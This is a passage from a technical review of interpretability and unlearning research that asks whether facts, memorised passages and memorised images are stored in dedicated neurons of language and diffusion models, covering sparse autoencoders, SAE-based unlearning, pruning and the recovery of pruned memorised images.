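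The sparsity penalty can also cause features to merge. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both active at strength 1, describing them separately gives a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if the language model handles colour and shape separately.

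Likewise, a large enough SAE might have a feature for the capital of Ireland simply because "Ireland" and "capital" often occur together, and a researcher could mistake the feature for a dedicated store of that fact.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split the Einstein feature into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with "E". Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it was also trained for sparsity, so its parts are no more certain to be the real units than the original features.

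Small SAEs also miss some information that larger ones capture. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, and adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions.

SAEs are likely to miss rare facts. Training minimises the average loss over tokens, so a feature for a name that occurs once in a hundred million tokens can barely reduce it. Even if the SAE learned such a feature, it might go unnoticed. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and such a name would be missing from about 90% of samples that size. In their largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. Most of the dead features are probably useless, but this measure can't distinguish them from features that are active only very rarely.

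The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. A private fact could be represented in the part they missed, so an auditor's failure to find a feature for it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't hold it.

### What features do inside the model

One reply is that the overall pattern remains when the dictionary changes. Chen and colleagues report that at least 87% of active features stayed in the expected region of the list when they made the dictionary up to eight times larger. This result is hard to interpret because the order of features in a dictionary is normally arbitrary, so two SAEs could have the same features in different places.

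Leask and colleagues doubt that any one dictionary size gives the true list of features, and suggest trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, the test of a feature is whether changing it has the expected effect on the model.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) provide evidence that many features pass this test. They predicted each feature's effects from the weights alone. They multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output vectors to find the tokens it promotes, and its encoder weights by the input vectors to find the tokens that activate it. They also calculated how the decoder direction would change the next attention layer's queries and the positions it attends to.

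In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though the exact share depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose. In 88–100% of paired comparisons, removing one of these features from a real run changed the predicted token's score more than removing a comparable feature did. Other features mainly steered attention. Removing one that affects a token's attention query changed the attention pattern, at the median, at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature.

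In Gemma 2, the number of attention features rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between short-range and full attention. Llama 3.1 8B, which does not alternate, lacks this pattern. An SAE that invented structure would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern, which suggests that the features reflect something about the model. However, a single feature may still combine several associations. A feature that promotes "Dublin" could be active for the capital of Ireland, the birthplace of James Joyce or a cheap flight, and its weights alone would not show which.

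### Unlearning through features

If features are useful for editing a model, an engineer should be able to use them to remove a topic with less damage than ordinary fine-tuning causes. Early results were discouraging. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and kept only those that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options.

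One feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model responded to text about evolution and adaptation. When Farrell and colleagues set it to zero, the model still answered a related question correctly with more than 99% probability. Forcing the feature to about −20 (its normal maximum was about 11) made the model choose one particular wrong answer with the same confidence. A model that had lost the knowledge should have been unsure, so the intervention looks more like inserting misleading information than deleting knowledge.

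They also compared the approach with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a few layers to disrupt activations on unwanted text while preserving them on ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing 10 to 50 features removed about as many correct answers as RMU, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more and harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. Replacing the chosen features' directions with random ones made the method much less effective in this model, but not in the older Gemma. In the older model, the features seem to have served mainly to detect the topic, after which almost any large disturbance spoiled the answer.

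Later researchers tried to make the interventions more precise or more lasting. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) sets selected features to fixed values only under certain conditions, while *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses features to guide changes to the model's weights.

Feature splitting makes it harder to find the true units, but it might help with unlearning by separating what should be forgotten from what should be kept. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models facts about invented authors from TOFU, a standard unlearning test. For each author to be forgotten, they suppressed the 50 to 500 features most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, which is the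 rise in the model's loss on that author divided by the rise on the others, and overlap, which is the share of the relevant features that were active for both that author and the others.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K features | Selectivity, 64K features | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
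| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models most, and overlap mostly fell as selectivity rose. Part of the gain may come from lower reconstruction error, since the loss after the intervention includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which larger dictionaries usually reduce. For example, if suppressing the features adds 0.6 to the loss on the target author and 0.1 on the others, and reconstruction error adds another 1.0 to both, the selectivity is 1.6/1.1, or about 1.5. If reconstruction error adds only 0.1, the selectivity is 3.5, although the features are no better separated. Hatua and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning, and they warn against presenting it as certified deletion.

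Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, did make that comparison. Their method, ARIA, trains a simple detector on SAE features and makes the model answer "I don't know" whenever the detector recognises the unwanted topic. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B on hazardous cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | MMLU |
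|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the error) | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Gradient difference (the same, plus training on data to keep) | 25.1% | 28.4% |
| NPO (training against the unwanted answers) | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| RMU | 25.7% | 33.4% |
| ARIA | 0.0% | 34.5% |

The 0% score greatly overstates how thorough ARIA is. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the fine-tuned models were already close to chance on this test. ARIA scores lower because "I don't know" always counts as wrong. Its advantage is a smaller loss of general knowledge, 1.4 percentage points compared with 2.5 for RMU and 12.9 for gradient ascent.

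Some of the remaining damage came from features unrelated to cybersecurity. One responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the hazardous examples, so it helped trigger the detector on harmless questions.

Li and colleagues tried to recover the answers by sampling up to 64 responses, rewriting the prompts and training the model further. Accuracy on the hazardous questions never rose above 0.25%. But the detector was running in all of these tests, and ARIA doesn't change the model's own weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector and get the original answers back.

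## Memorised passages and facts under pruning

Unlike ARIA, pruning permanently removes weights or neurons from the model. If an association has its own weights, pruning them should delete that association and little else, but if it shares them with other associations, those should be damaged too. Researchers have tried this on facts and on passages that language models reproduce word for word.

### Choosing what to remove

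Engineers usually prune a model to make it smaller, so most pruning scores look for the weights that matter least. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a method from 2023, also takes account of how active each input is. It gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

where $\|X_j\|$ is the norm (overall size) of input $j$ across a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 on an input with a norm of 10 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, and Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight. A related method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes.

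To find the neurons behind one passage, researchers can train a mask. They multiply each neuron's activation by a mask value $m_i$, freeze the model's weights, and adjust only the mask to minimise

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the model's error on passage $x$. The penalty pushes the mask values towards zero, so high values should remain only on neurons that help the model recite the passage.

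A mask like this is meant to keep a small set of neurons that is sufficient, but the full model may not need that set. In the toy table of four neurons and three facts, a mask for the Oslo fact could keep B and drop C, even though removing B from the full model would leave the fact intact.

### Sentences written into known neurons

Nobody knows which neurons store a passage a model learned in ordinary training, so it is hard to check whether a search has found the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing which neurons would store each sentence. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was older. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons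 at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the copy had memorised the sentence.

They then tried five ways of finding the neurons again. Two used learned masks. These were Slimming (the version above) and Hard Concrete, which pushes the mask values close to 0 or 1 so that training resembles actual removal. The third was integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons. The fourth ranked neurons by how much the error rose when each was zeroed alone, and the fifth ranked them by the size of their output.

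Hard Concrete did best overall. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of GPT2-XL's neurons and the method could select 0.1% of the neurons in each layer, it found 47.5% of the right ones, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The true figure may be higher, since some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to recall. The sentences were confined to a few neurons only because the researchers had frozen everything else, so this test evaluates the search methods but doesn't show how ordinary training stores a passage.

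### Removing a passage the model already knew

Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorised passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. The GPT2-XL set includes quotations, poems, software licences and contact details. They zeroed the neurons that each method identified for one passage, then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in all the others. The model was always given the correct preceding text, so a wrong prediction did not affect later ones.

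The deletion columns give losses in percentage points after each method removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, or about 1,500 neurons in total in GPT2-XL.

| Method | Written neurons found (GPT2-XL) | Loss on the passage (GPT2-XL) | Loss on other passages (GPT2-XL) | Loss on the passage (Pythia 6.9B) | Loss on other passages (Pythia 6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
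| Slimming | 35.4% | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 14.3% | 46.1 | 4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of output | 7.5% | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method found neurons that mattered far more to the chosen passage than to the others, but none found neurons that mattered only to it. The loss of 14.7 points is an average over about 500 other passages, so the total loss across them is large.

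The masks remove more of the passage, but they are not more selective. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, removing 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score on the passage by 29.0 points and on the others by 3.7. With integrated gradients, a similar drop of 30.3 points required removing 0.5% of neurons, but the others fell by only 2.1 points. The neurons selected by the mask were more influential and more widely shared.

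Removing the neurons for one passage often damaged the model's recall of related passages. For example, removing those for one postal address hurt other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Some web pages collect famous quotations from many books, so GPT2-XL may have learned these passages together. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

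Two further results suggest that storage is spread across many neurons and layers. Zeroing neurons one at a time is the most direct way to measure their importance, but it did not find the most damaging groups, so the effect of removing one neuron is a poor guide to the effect of removing several together. Chang and colleagues also used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove. Removing neurons from across 47 layers erased more of the passage than removing them all from any single layer except layer 1, where the removal also badly damaged the other passages.

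### An attention head that looks for rare words

Chang and colleagues searched only the MLP blocks. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched all of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 met this standard.

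The researchers computed how sensitive the error on each paragraph was to each weight. For memorised paragraphs, the sensitivity was lower overall but more concentrated in the lower layers. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attended to rare words more consistently than any other head in that layer, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency rank and the attention it received. Rare words also mattered to recitation. In one example, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

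Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. If so, the head resembles the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which seem to give access to facts stored elsewhere. The model would use the head for every memorised paragraph, so removing it could not delete just one paragraph.

They also tried to unlearn paragraphs by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten training steps removed memorised text at least as well as training all the weights did. This did less damage to other paragraphs, but still had difficulty leaving them unchanged. Training a random 0.1% did not work. This is a useful control, but weights with large gradients are by definition the ones where a small change has the most effect. As with ROME, the result shows where an engineer can disrupt the text, which may be stored more widely.

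### Why recitation depends on general language ability

A model can recite a passage without having stored every word of it. Given "Once upon a", any good language model will continue with "time". In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) measured how much recitation relies on this kind of prediction. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data, except that one copy also saw a set of new passages repeatedly. The other copy served as the control.

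The control correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other copy recited. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which examines attention in three larger Pythia models, likewise finds that a significant share of passages that count as memorised are guessed. A model would therefore still be able to predict part of a passage after a perfect deletion, so not all of the accuracy that remained in Chang and colleagues' tests is evidence that deletion failed.

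Huang and colleagues then asked whether the remaining 75% depended on new machinery. They copied activations from the model that knew the passages into the control, and compared three success rates for producing the next memorised token. For an MLP block, the ratio was

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

In all three cases they copied the stream that the block adds to. For $p_{\text{none}}$, the block used the control's own input. For $p_{\text{in}}$, it used the other model's input but kept the control's weights. For $p_{\text{out}}$, they also copied the block's output. If the rates were 10%, 40% and 60% respectively, $R$ would be 0.6, meaning that the control's weights could produce 60% of the block's effect on the rate without having been trained on the passage.

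In most layers of the 160-million-parameter model, $R$ was above 0.5. It fell to about 0.3 in the MLP blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4, so these blocks are the most likely places for stored text. The two models shared part of the computation even in these blocks. Copying activations from a single layer could make the control produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four, so no single layer's state contained the passage.

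Later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of text than earlier ones, and passages with shuffled tokens were usually harder to memorise. Both results fit this account, because model quality and token order should matter less if a model simply attached each passage to its own neurons.

Huang and colleagues also retested the unlearning methods, using GPT-Neo 125M. They changed the prompt's length or replaced some of its words with similar ones, and measured the longest stretch of the original 50-token continuation that any version of the prompt recovered.

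| Method | Original prompt | Changed length | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training a few selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The new figures are the best of about 1,000 prompts, and some of the longer prompts included up to 20 tokens of the continuation, so an increase is unsurprising. The increase still matters for privacy, because someone trying to extract a passage can also try many prompts. Neuron pruning was the most robust method, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when the prompts changed, so it may have lost both the passage and some of its ability to write.

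### Removing rarely used directions

If passages share neurons, directions may separate them better than neurons do. Merullo and colleagues used directions to remove wrong labels from a vision transformer, and applied the same method to OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data.

The method divides a weight matrix $W$ into components and ranks them by curvature, which measures how sharply the average error rises when a component changes. From about 20 million tokens of text, it records how the matrix's inputs vary together and how the error gradients at its outputs vary together. Each record yields a set of perpendicular directions: $v_j$ for the inputs, with strengths $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ for the gradients, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Every pair of directions gives one component:

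$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i\, \mu_j$$

The method selects components from highest curvature to lowest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the strengths are 4 and 1 for the gradients and 9 and 1 for the inputs. Multiplying each gradient strength by each input strength gives curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. With a threshold of 60%, the method keeps only the component with curvature 36, which accounts for 72% of the total.

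Averaging curvature over passages lowers the ranking of specialised components. A component with a curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and zero on the rest has an average of 0.01, while a component with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1.

Merullo and colleagues edited three late layers, 23 to 25. They compared their method with a cruder one that drops each matrix's smallest components, and with Balanced Subnet, which learns a mask over individual weights. Only Balanced Subnet needed examples of memorised text to make the edit, although the researchers used such examples to choose the layers and settings for all three methods.

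| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations were held out from all the methods, and the mask left most of them intact, so the weights it removed were partly specific to the kind of passage it was trained on. The mask also made the model write nonsense when given memorised text, often repeating the word "measure". This looks more like a disruption triggered by such text than a clean deletion. The two component methods performed almost equally, which is a reason not to treat low curvature as a unique mark of memorised text.

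Removing low-curvature components affected other abilities unequally:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

Pruning reduced factual recall more than reasoning but less than recitation, and the effect varied greatly by type of fact. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, a relation rare in training text, fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Common facts may be easier to recover from shared components, or the model may store them in more than one way.

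The losses in arithmetic were quite specific. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, but Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature components could also contain precise mechanisms for calculation. A rarely used component is therefore not necessarily a stored example.

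These findings are about directions and don't show that memorised text has its own neurons. Each component combines a direction across all the inputs with a direction across all the outputs. Removing one slightly changes what almost every neuron in the layer responds to, without switching any of them off. Merullo and colleagues also removed a very large number of components together and did not look for the ones that a single passage depends on, so one component may serve many passages. They expect that further training could bring back some of the memorised text.

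### Facts in pruned models

Pruning a whole model for efficiency also removes facts before many other abilities. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* by using SparseGPT to prune four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%.

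| Task | Weights removed at that point |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Web search questions from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting text | 50% |
| Search questions with a supporting text | 60% |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the known answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Forgetting may account for part of the 70%, because a model that has lost the true answer is more likely to repeat the false one in the text.

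Jin and colleagues found the same order of losses when they compared models that had been small from the start. These models had not been pruned, so their weaker recall cannot be due to the loss of particular neurons. This favours the simpler explanation that a model with fewer weights has room for fewer facts, as in the small networks whose capacity can be calculated.

Later research shows that pruning can impair other abilities before it removes facts. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models with whole layers removed recovered up to 90% of their original performance on classification tasks after further training, but they remained poor at arithmetic and at producing balanced brackets. One pruned model still had problems with simple arithmetic after further training on nearly 100 billion tokens.

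A pruned model may score lower on a test without having lost what the test measures. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, after pruning with SparseGPT or Wanda. Some reached the right answer but then kept repeating themselves instead of giving it as their final answer, so the test marked them wrong. A pruned model that fails a factual question could likewise still store the fact, as the overloaded matrix memory did.

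Even if pruning really does remove facts and leave grammar intact, either dedicated or distributed storage could explain it. If Peru has a dedicated neuron, that neuron is almost always inactive in a text sample that seldom mentions Peru. Its output weights then have Wanda scores near zero, so Wanda removes them early and the model loses the fact that Lima is the capital. If thousands of shared weights store that fact instead, pruning slightly changes the answer scores for every fact. In the small trained matrices described earlier, most right answers scored only slightly higher than the best wrong one. Facts with the smallest margins would be lost first, and Lima could be among them.

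The accounts differ on how removing one fact should affect others. If the fact has its own neuron, removing that neuron should leave the network's score for Bolivia's capital unchanged. If the weights are shared, pruning them should shift the scores of many other facts, even when the top answers stay the same. An average score on trivia questions cannot show this difference.

Finding that a model needs certain neurons to recall a fact can be misleading if those neurons are not specific to the fact. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse, raising its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The model would presumably also fail to recall the capital of Peru, but the search for these neurons finds the same ones whatever text it uses, so they cannot be a store for that fact.

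### Searching for the weights behind chosen facts

*Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) trains masks to find subnetworks whose removal suppresses a set of target facts but preserves other facts and general language ability. It found such subnetworks. Models without them could no longer state the target facts, and they also did worse after fine-tuning on tasks that required those facts. The second result makes it less likely that the removal had only stopped the models from answering one form of question.

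This is stronger evidence than a fall in trivia scores, and it is encouraging for deletion. But a mask over individual weights has so many possible settings that a search can find a selective set of weights even in a fully distributed memory. The plain-sum matrix from the small networks is an example. If it has 1,000 dimensions and stores 10,000 facts, and every entry of the keys and values is randomly $+1/\sqrt{1000}$ or $-1/\sqrt{1000}$, then every fact makes a contribution of the same magnitude to each of the million weights.

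Each weight still raises or lowers Dublin's score slightly, typically by 0.0001, because the other facts have made some weights larger than others. Zeroing the 3,300 weights that raise it most, about 0.3% of the total, reduces Dublin's score from 1 to about 0, since each contributes roughly 0.0003. About half of these weights also raised Oslo's score and the other half lowered it, so their effects nearly cancel and Oslo loses only about 0.03.

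None of the 3,300 weights is dedicated to the Dublin fact, even though the deletion looks almost perfectly selective. Repeating the search for Oslo would show this, because the two sets would share about half their weights, whereas sets of dedicated weights would not overlap. To show that a fact has its own weights, a researcher therefore has to find the sets for many facts and compare them, as well as check that each deletion leaves the other facts intact.

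An engineer who only wants to delete Dublin may not care whether its weights are dedicated or shared, but the difference matters when there are many facts to delete. The engineer could remove dedicated weights one set at a time without affecting anything else. In the plain-sum matrix, each deletion lowers the score of every remaining fact by about 3%, so 30 deletions would lower the scores by more than half.

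## Memorised images in Stable Diffusion

Image generators can memorise pictures much as language models memorise passages, and researchers have tried pruning both kinds of model. Most of the work on image generators uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public caption-to-image model from 2022. One team traced some of its memorised pictures to a single neuron each. Two years later, a team with several of the same members switched off the neurons found by this method and still recovered almost all the pictures.

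### How a caption produces a copy

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, it receives images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, which depends on a number called the random seed, and removes some of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. A text encoder called CLIP turns the caption into 77 vectors, the text embedding. The denoising network reads these vectors through cross-attention layers, which compute

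$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(zW_Q)(yW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) yW_V$$

Here $z$ holds vectors for different parts of the image, $y$ is the text embedding and $d$ is a scaling factor. The softmax sets how much each part of the image draws on each text vector, and $yW_V$ holds the information that part receives. Researchers call the entries of $yW_V$ values, but these are activations, whereas the values of an MLP neuron are output weights.

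Stable Diffusion normally produces different pictures from the same caption when the seed changes. For some captions, however, every seed produces nearly the same picture, a copy of the training image that had this caption. Such images often appeared many times in the training data.

The copying can begin at the first step, as Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, show mathematically for a model that makes ideal predictions. At each step, the model predicts the finished image twice, once with the caption ($\hat x_c$) and once without it ($\hat x_\emptyset$), and exaggerates the difference:

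$$\hat x = \hat x_\emptyset + g\,(\hat x_c - \hat x_\emptyset)$$

At the first step the input is pure noise, so the prediction without the caption is close to the average training image. If training made the error on this caption and image small enough, the prediction with the caption is already close to that image, whatever the noise. If one number in the image's representation averages 0.2 over the training set and is 0.3 in the memorised image, a typical $g$ of 7 makes the first combined prediction 0.9. This exaggerated result feeds into the next step, where it can pull even the prediction without the caption towards the memorised image.

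The caption's words affect the image mostly through a summary vector. CLIP fills any unused places among the 77 with its end-of-text token, and the vectors there are nearly identical to the end-of-text vector, which summarises the whole caption. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested 458 captions that reliably produce copies of training images. They compared images using SSCD, a similarity score from a copy-detection network, on which identical images score 1. Blanking the word vectors gave images that scored 0.42 against the original output, while blanking the end-of-text and padding vectors instead gave a score of 0.04.

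### NeMo

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for memorised images, using 500 captions that earlier researchers had identified as memorised. They classed 112 captions as producing exact copies of training images and 388 as producing partial copies, which repeat a composition or an object but vary in details such as the pattern on a phone case. They searched the value layers of the first seven cross-attention blocks, because the caption reaches the denoising network only through cross-attention. They counted each entry of the value vectors as a neuron.

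Their method, NeMo, works as follows for each caption:

1. It measures memorisation by running one denoising step from ten seeds and comparing the resulting changes. For a memorised caption, the changes resemble each other and already show the structure of the final picture. A caption counts as memorised if the similarity exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.
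2. It selects candidate neurons whose activation is unusual for the caption. It scores them by $z$, as in the search for entity cells, but uses absolute activations averaged over the text vectors and compares them with ordinary captions. NeMo switches off every neuron with a $z$ beyond 5 in either direction. While the caption still counts as memorised, it lowers this limit by 0.25 at a time and also adds the most active neurons in each layer.
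3. It refines the list by switching candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then a neuron at a time. If the similarity stays below the threshold, those neurons stay on and leave the list.

Refinement greatly shortened the lists. The last two rows of this table show the SSCD similarity between images from the altered model and images from the original model.

| Median | Exact copies | Partial copies |
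|---|---|---|
| Neurons before refinement | 26.5 | 674.5 |
| Neurons after refinement | 4 | 21 |
| Similarity with these neurons off | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Similarity with as many random neurons off | 0.999 | 0.997 |

NeMo traced 28 of the exact copies to a single neuron each, and two-thirds of all the exact copies to five or fewer. About a third of the partial copies involved 50 or more neurons. For a few captions, mostly ones that produce partial copies, NeMo identified over 100 neurons, and switching them all off still didn't stop the copying. Switching off up to 750 of the neurons NeMo identified had little effect on the quality of images for ordinary captions.

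NeMo can list a single neuron for an image that depends on several. Suppose a copy appears only if five neurons are all on, and NeMo has switched off all five. Switching the first back on does not restore the copy, so NeMo drops that neuron from the list and leaves it on. The same happens with the next three. Switching on the fifth restores the copy, so only the fifth stays on the list. NeMo handles redundancy better. If either of two neurons can trigger the copy, switching on either one restores it, so both stay on the list.

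Some of these neurons also contribute to several images. In the first value layer, one neuron helps trigger several pictures of people and another helps trigger several podcast covers. Together they account for 17% of the exact copies, or about 19 images. In the third layer, two neurons help trigger partial copies of iPhone cases. These neurons matter far more to memorised pictures than random neurons do, but they are not dedicated to one picture. Switching off the podcast neuron to remove a single cover would also affect the others.

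### A common set of weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, proposed that memorised images in general depend on one small set of weights. They examined the second layer of the feed-forward blocks in Stable Diffusion v1.5, which correspond to the MLP blocks of a language model. They scored each weight as Wanda does, by multiplying its size by the size of its input, but removed the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest. They removed a weight if it was among the top 1% in its row for a group of memorised captions and scored higher for them than for an empty caption.

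They did this for ten groups of ten captions. The groups produced very similar sets of weights, and removing the set found from any one group also reduced copying for captions outside that group. They also trained the model on 100 images, each repeated 50 times. A known extraction method recovered eight of these images before pruning and none afterwards.

The overlap is evidence against dedicated storage of each image. If pictures of a podcast cover and a backpack depend on the same weights, those weights aren't dedicated to either. They may not even be specific to memorisation. Because the comparison was with an empty caption, a weight that matters for every real caption could also have been selected. Scoring the weights on ordinary captions would show how many of them matter for those captions too.

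### Recovering the pictures after pruning

NeMo and Wanda both stop most copying when the user enters the original caption. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pictures were still in the model. Their method, DoRI, keeps the pruned weights fixed and searches for a different text embedding that makes the model produce a given picture. The search starts from the caption's embedding or a random one and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the model's error on that picture. The resulting embedding need not correspond to any possible caption. The search requires the picture and full access to the weights.

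In the table, a picture counts as reproduced if at least one of ten generated images has an SSCD score above 0.7 against the training image. The last column is a control, using pictures that the original model had not memorised.

| Adjustments to the embedding | After NeMo | After Wanda | Never memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original caption) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
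| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 72% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

The control is needed because a long enough search can produce any picture. The embedding contains 59,136 adjustable numbers, while the compressed image the model generates has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this with 100 ordinary photographs, and the model reproduced all of them after 1,000 adjustments. They therefore limited the search to 50 adjustments. Typical unmemorised photographs needed about 500, and even pictures the model had generated from ordinary captions needed about 200. So the model's general ability to draw memorised pictures does not explain why the search recovers them so quickly.

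The evidence is strongest for NeMo, where a single adjustment brought back most of the pictures. It is somewhat weaker for Wanda. Fifty adjustments raised the average similarity for unmemorised pictures from 0.17 to 0.48, so the search itself creates some similarity. The pictures recovered after pruning with Wanda averaged 0.76, just above the threshold of 0.7, and some of that may come from the search. However, the large gap between 72% and 2% shows that the pruned model still held much of what it had memorised.

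Stronger pruning either left the memorised pictures recoverable or badly damaged the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated NeMo five times, each time searching for new embeddings and switching off the neurons behind them. New searches still recovered at least 99% of the pictures in every round. Using Wanda to remove 10% of the weights instead of 1% reduced recovery to 1%, but a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 14.4 to 37.3, and pictures for captions similar to the memorised ones also got worse.

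The same pattern appeared in Stable Diffusion v2.0, although the test covered only 32 pictures. After NeMo, the model could still produce 6% of them from their captions and 100% from optimised embeddings. After Wanda, the figures were 0% and 53%.

### Triggers, activations and weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, and they offer three further lines of evidence for this.

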